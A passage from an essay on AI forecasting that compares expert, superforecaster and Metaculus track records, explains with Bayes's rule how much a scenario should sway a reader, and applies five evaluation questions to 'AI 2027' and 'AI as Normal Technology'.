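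Their record on AI is mixed, and they have often underestimated progress. The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt ran a forecasting contest on AI benchmarks from 2021 to 2023. According to Sarma and colleagues, both AI experts and *superforecasters*, generalists with excellent records on other subjects, underestimated progress on tests such as MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. They had considered a score as high as the actual one very unlikely. The Metaculus crowd's forecasts and Steinhardt's own were the most accurate. AI researchers improved in the second year, but the superforecasters' estimates were again too low.

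Panels did better in 2025. The median respondent to a forecasting survey by the website AI Digest was almost exactly right about FrontierMath, but again predicted too little progress in hacking. *AI 2027* predicted too much progress for that year, and events moved at about two-thirds of its pace. A reader in early 2025 would have done well to expect progress somewhere between the two forecasts.

Long-range forecasts have moved much further. In 2020 the Metaculus median for AGI was about 2070, fifty years away, and by early 2026 it was about 2033, seven years away. AI researchers surveyed in 2022 and 2023 also moved their forecasts earlier. Their median date for machines that outperform people at every task went from 2060 to 2047, and for the full automation of labour from 2164 to 2116.

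Such large revisions mean that either the old forecasts or the new ones are badly wrong, but nobody can tell which yet because AGI has not arrived. Sarma and colleagues consider the direction of the shift a robust signal but any specific date unreliable. They also warn that Metaculus has to define AGI narrowly enough to judge whether it has arrived, which probably makes its dates earlier than those in surveys.

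Experts also disagree so much that a median can be misleading. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey, one quarter of the experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30%. The median expert expected AI to rank with the most important technology of a century by 2040. A planner who sees only the median does not learn that many experts reject it, or why.

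Panels are therefore a useful check on scenarios, but not a neutral one, because their members read the same news as everyone else and a popular scenario may influence their answers.

### How much a story should change a reader's mind

A convincing scenario is evidence for its conclusion only if it would be harder to write in a world where the conclusion is false. Suppose a reader gives an intelligence explosion by 2030 a 10% chance. Skilled writers could produce a convincing story about such an explosion in perhaps 90% of the worlds where it happens by then and 80% of the worlds where it doesn't. By Bayes's rule, reading the story should raise the reader's estimate only to about 11%.

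A surprising prediction that comes true can raise the probability of an explosion much more. If the prediction had a 60% chance of coming true in the worlds with an explosion and a 20% chance in the others, its success should raise that probability from 10% to 25%. Adding detail to a scenario therefore can't satisfy Thorstad's demand for strong evidence, but a good record of predictions on the points where fast and slow futures differ would partly satisfy it.

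A story alone should sway readers more if they gave the explosion a low probability because they could see no way for it to happen. They are like the forecasters who had not thought of Poland. A coherent route removes their reason for doubt, but they still need other evidence to judge how likely that route is.

This suggests five questions to ask about a scenario:

1. Do the authors say whether they are predicting, exploring or recommending, and give a probability if they are predicting?
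2. Which assumptions produce the conclusion, and how much does it change when they change?
3. Does independent evidence support those assumptions?
4. Will anything happen soon that this scenario expects and its rivals don't?
5. Have the authors said in advance what would change their minds, and what policies they are assuming?

*AI 2027* does well on the first question, although many readers missed the probabilities. On the second, the authors published enough for titotal to show that the date depends heavily on the shape of one curve. The scenario is weakest on independent evidence, because its most important inputs came from judgement. METR's finding at Anthropic has since supported the claim that AI would noticeably speed up research by 2026, but it doesn't support the much larger multipliers that the scenario relies on in 2027.

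*AI 2027* is strongest on the fourth question. It expects AI to do all of a leading company's coding by March 2027 and to surpass the best human researchers by August, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect 2027 to look much like 2025. *AI 2027* has also publicly revised its dates, both earlier and later. A reader can reasonably conclude that full automation of AI research within a few years is a serious possibility. The scenario gives much less reason to believe in the theft, the committee vote or the biological weapon, and it never claimed high confidence in those details.

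Economic history and most adoption figures up to 2026 support the central assumption of *AI as Normal Technology*, that organisations change slowly. However, that evidence comes from outside the AI companies and is of little use for judging whether AI can automate research inside them. Narayanan and Kapoor call the future they describe the median outcome but don't say how wide the range around it is, so a reader can't tell whether they give an intelligence explosion a 1% or a 20% chance.

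Their near-term predictions are also worded too loosely to fail easily, although they have clearly accepted that strong AGI in use within a decade would prove them wrong. A reader has good reason to share their view of how hospitals, courts and factories will adopt AI over the next few years. To be as confident about their view of AI research, the reader would need evidence that people remain necessary there. For example, leading companies might still depend on human researchers to choose their experiments at the end of 2027.
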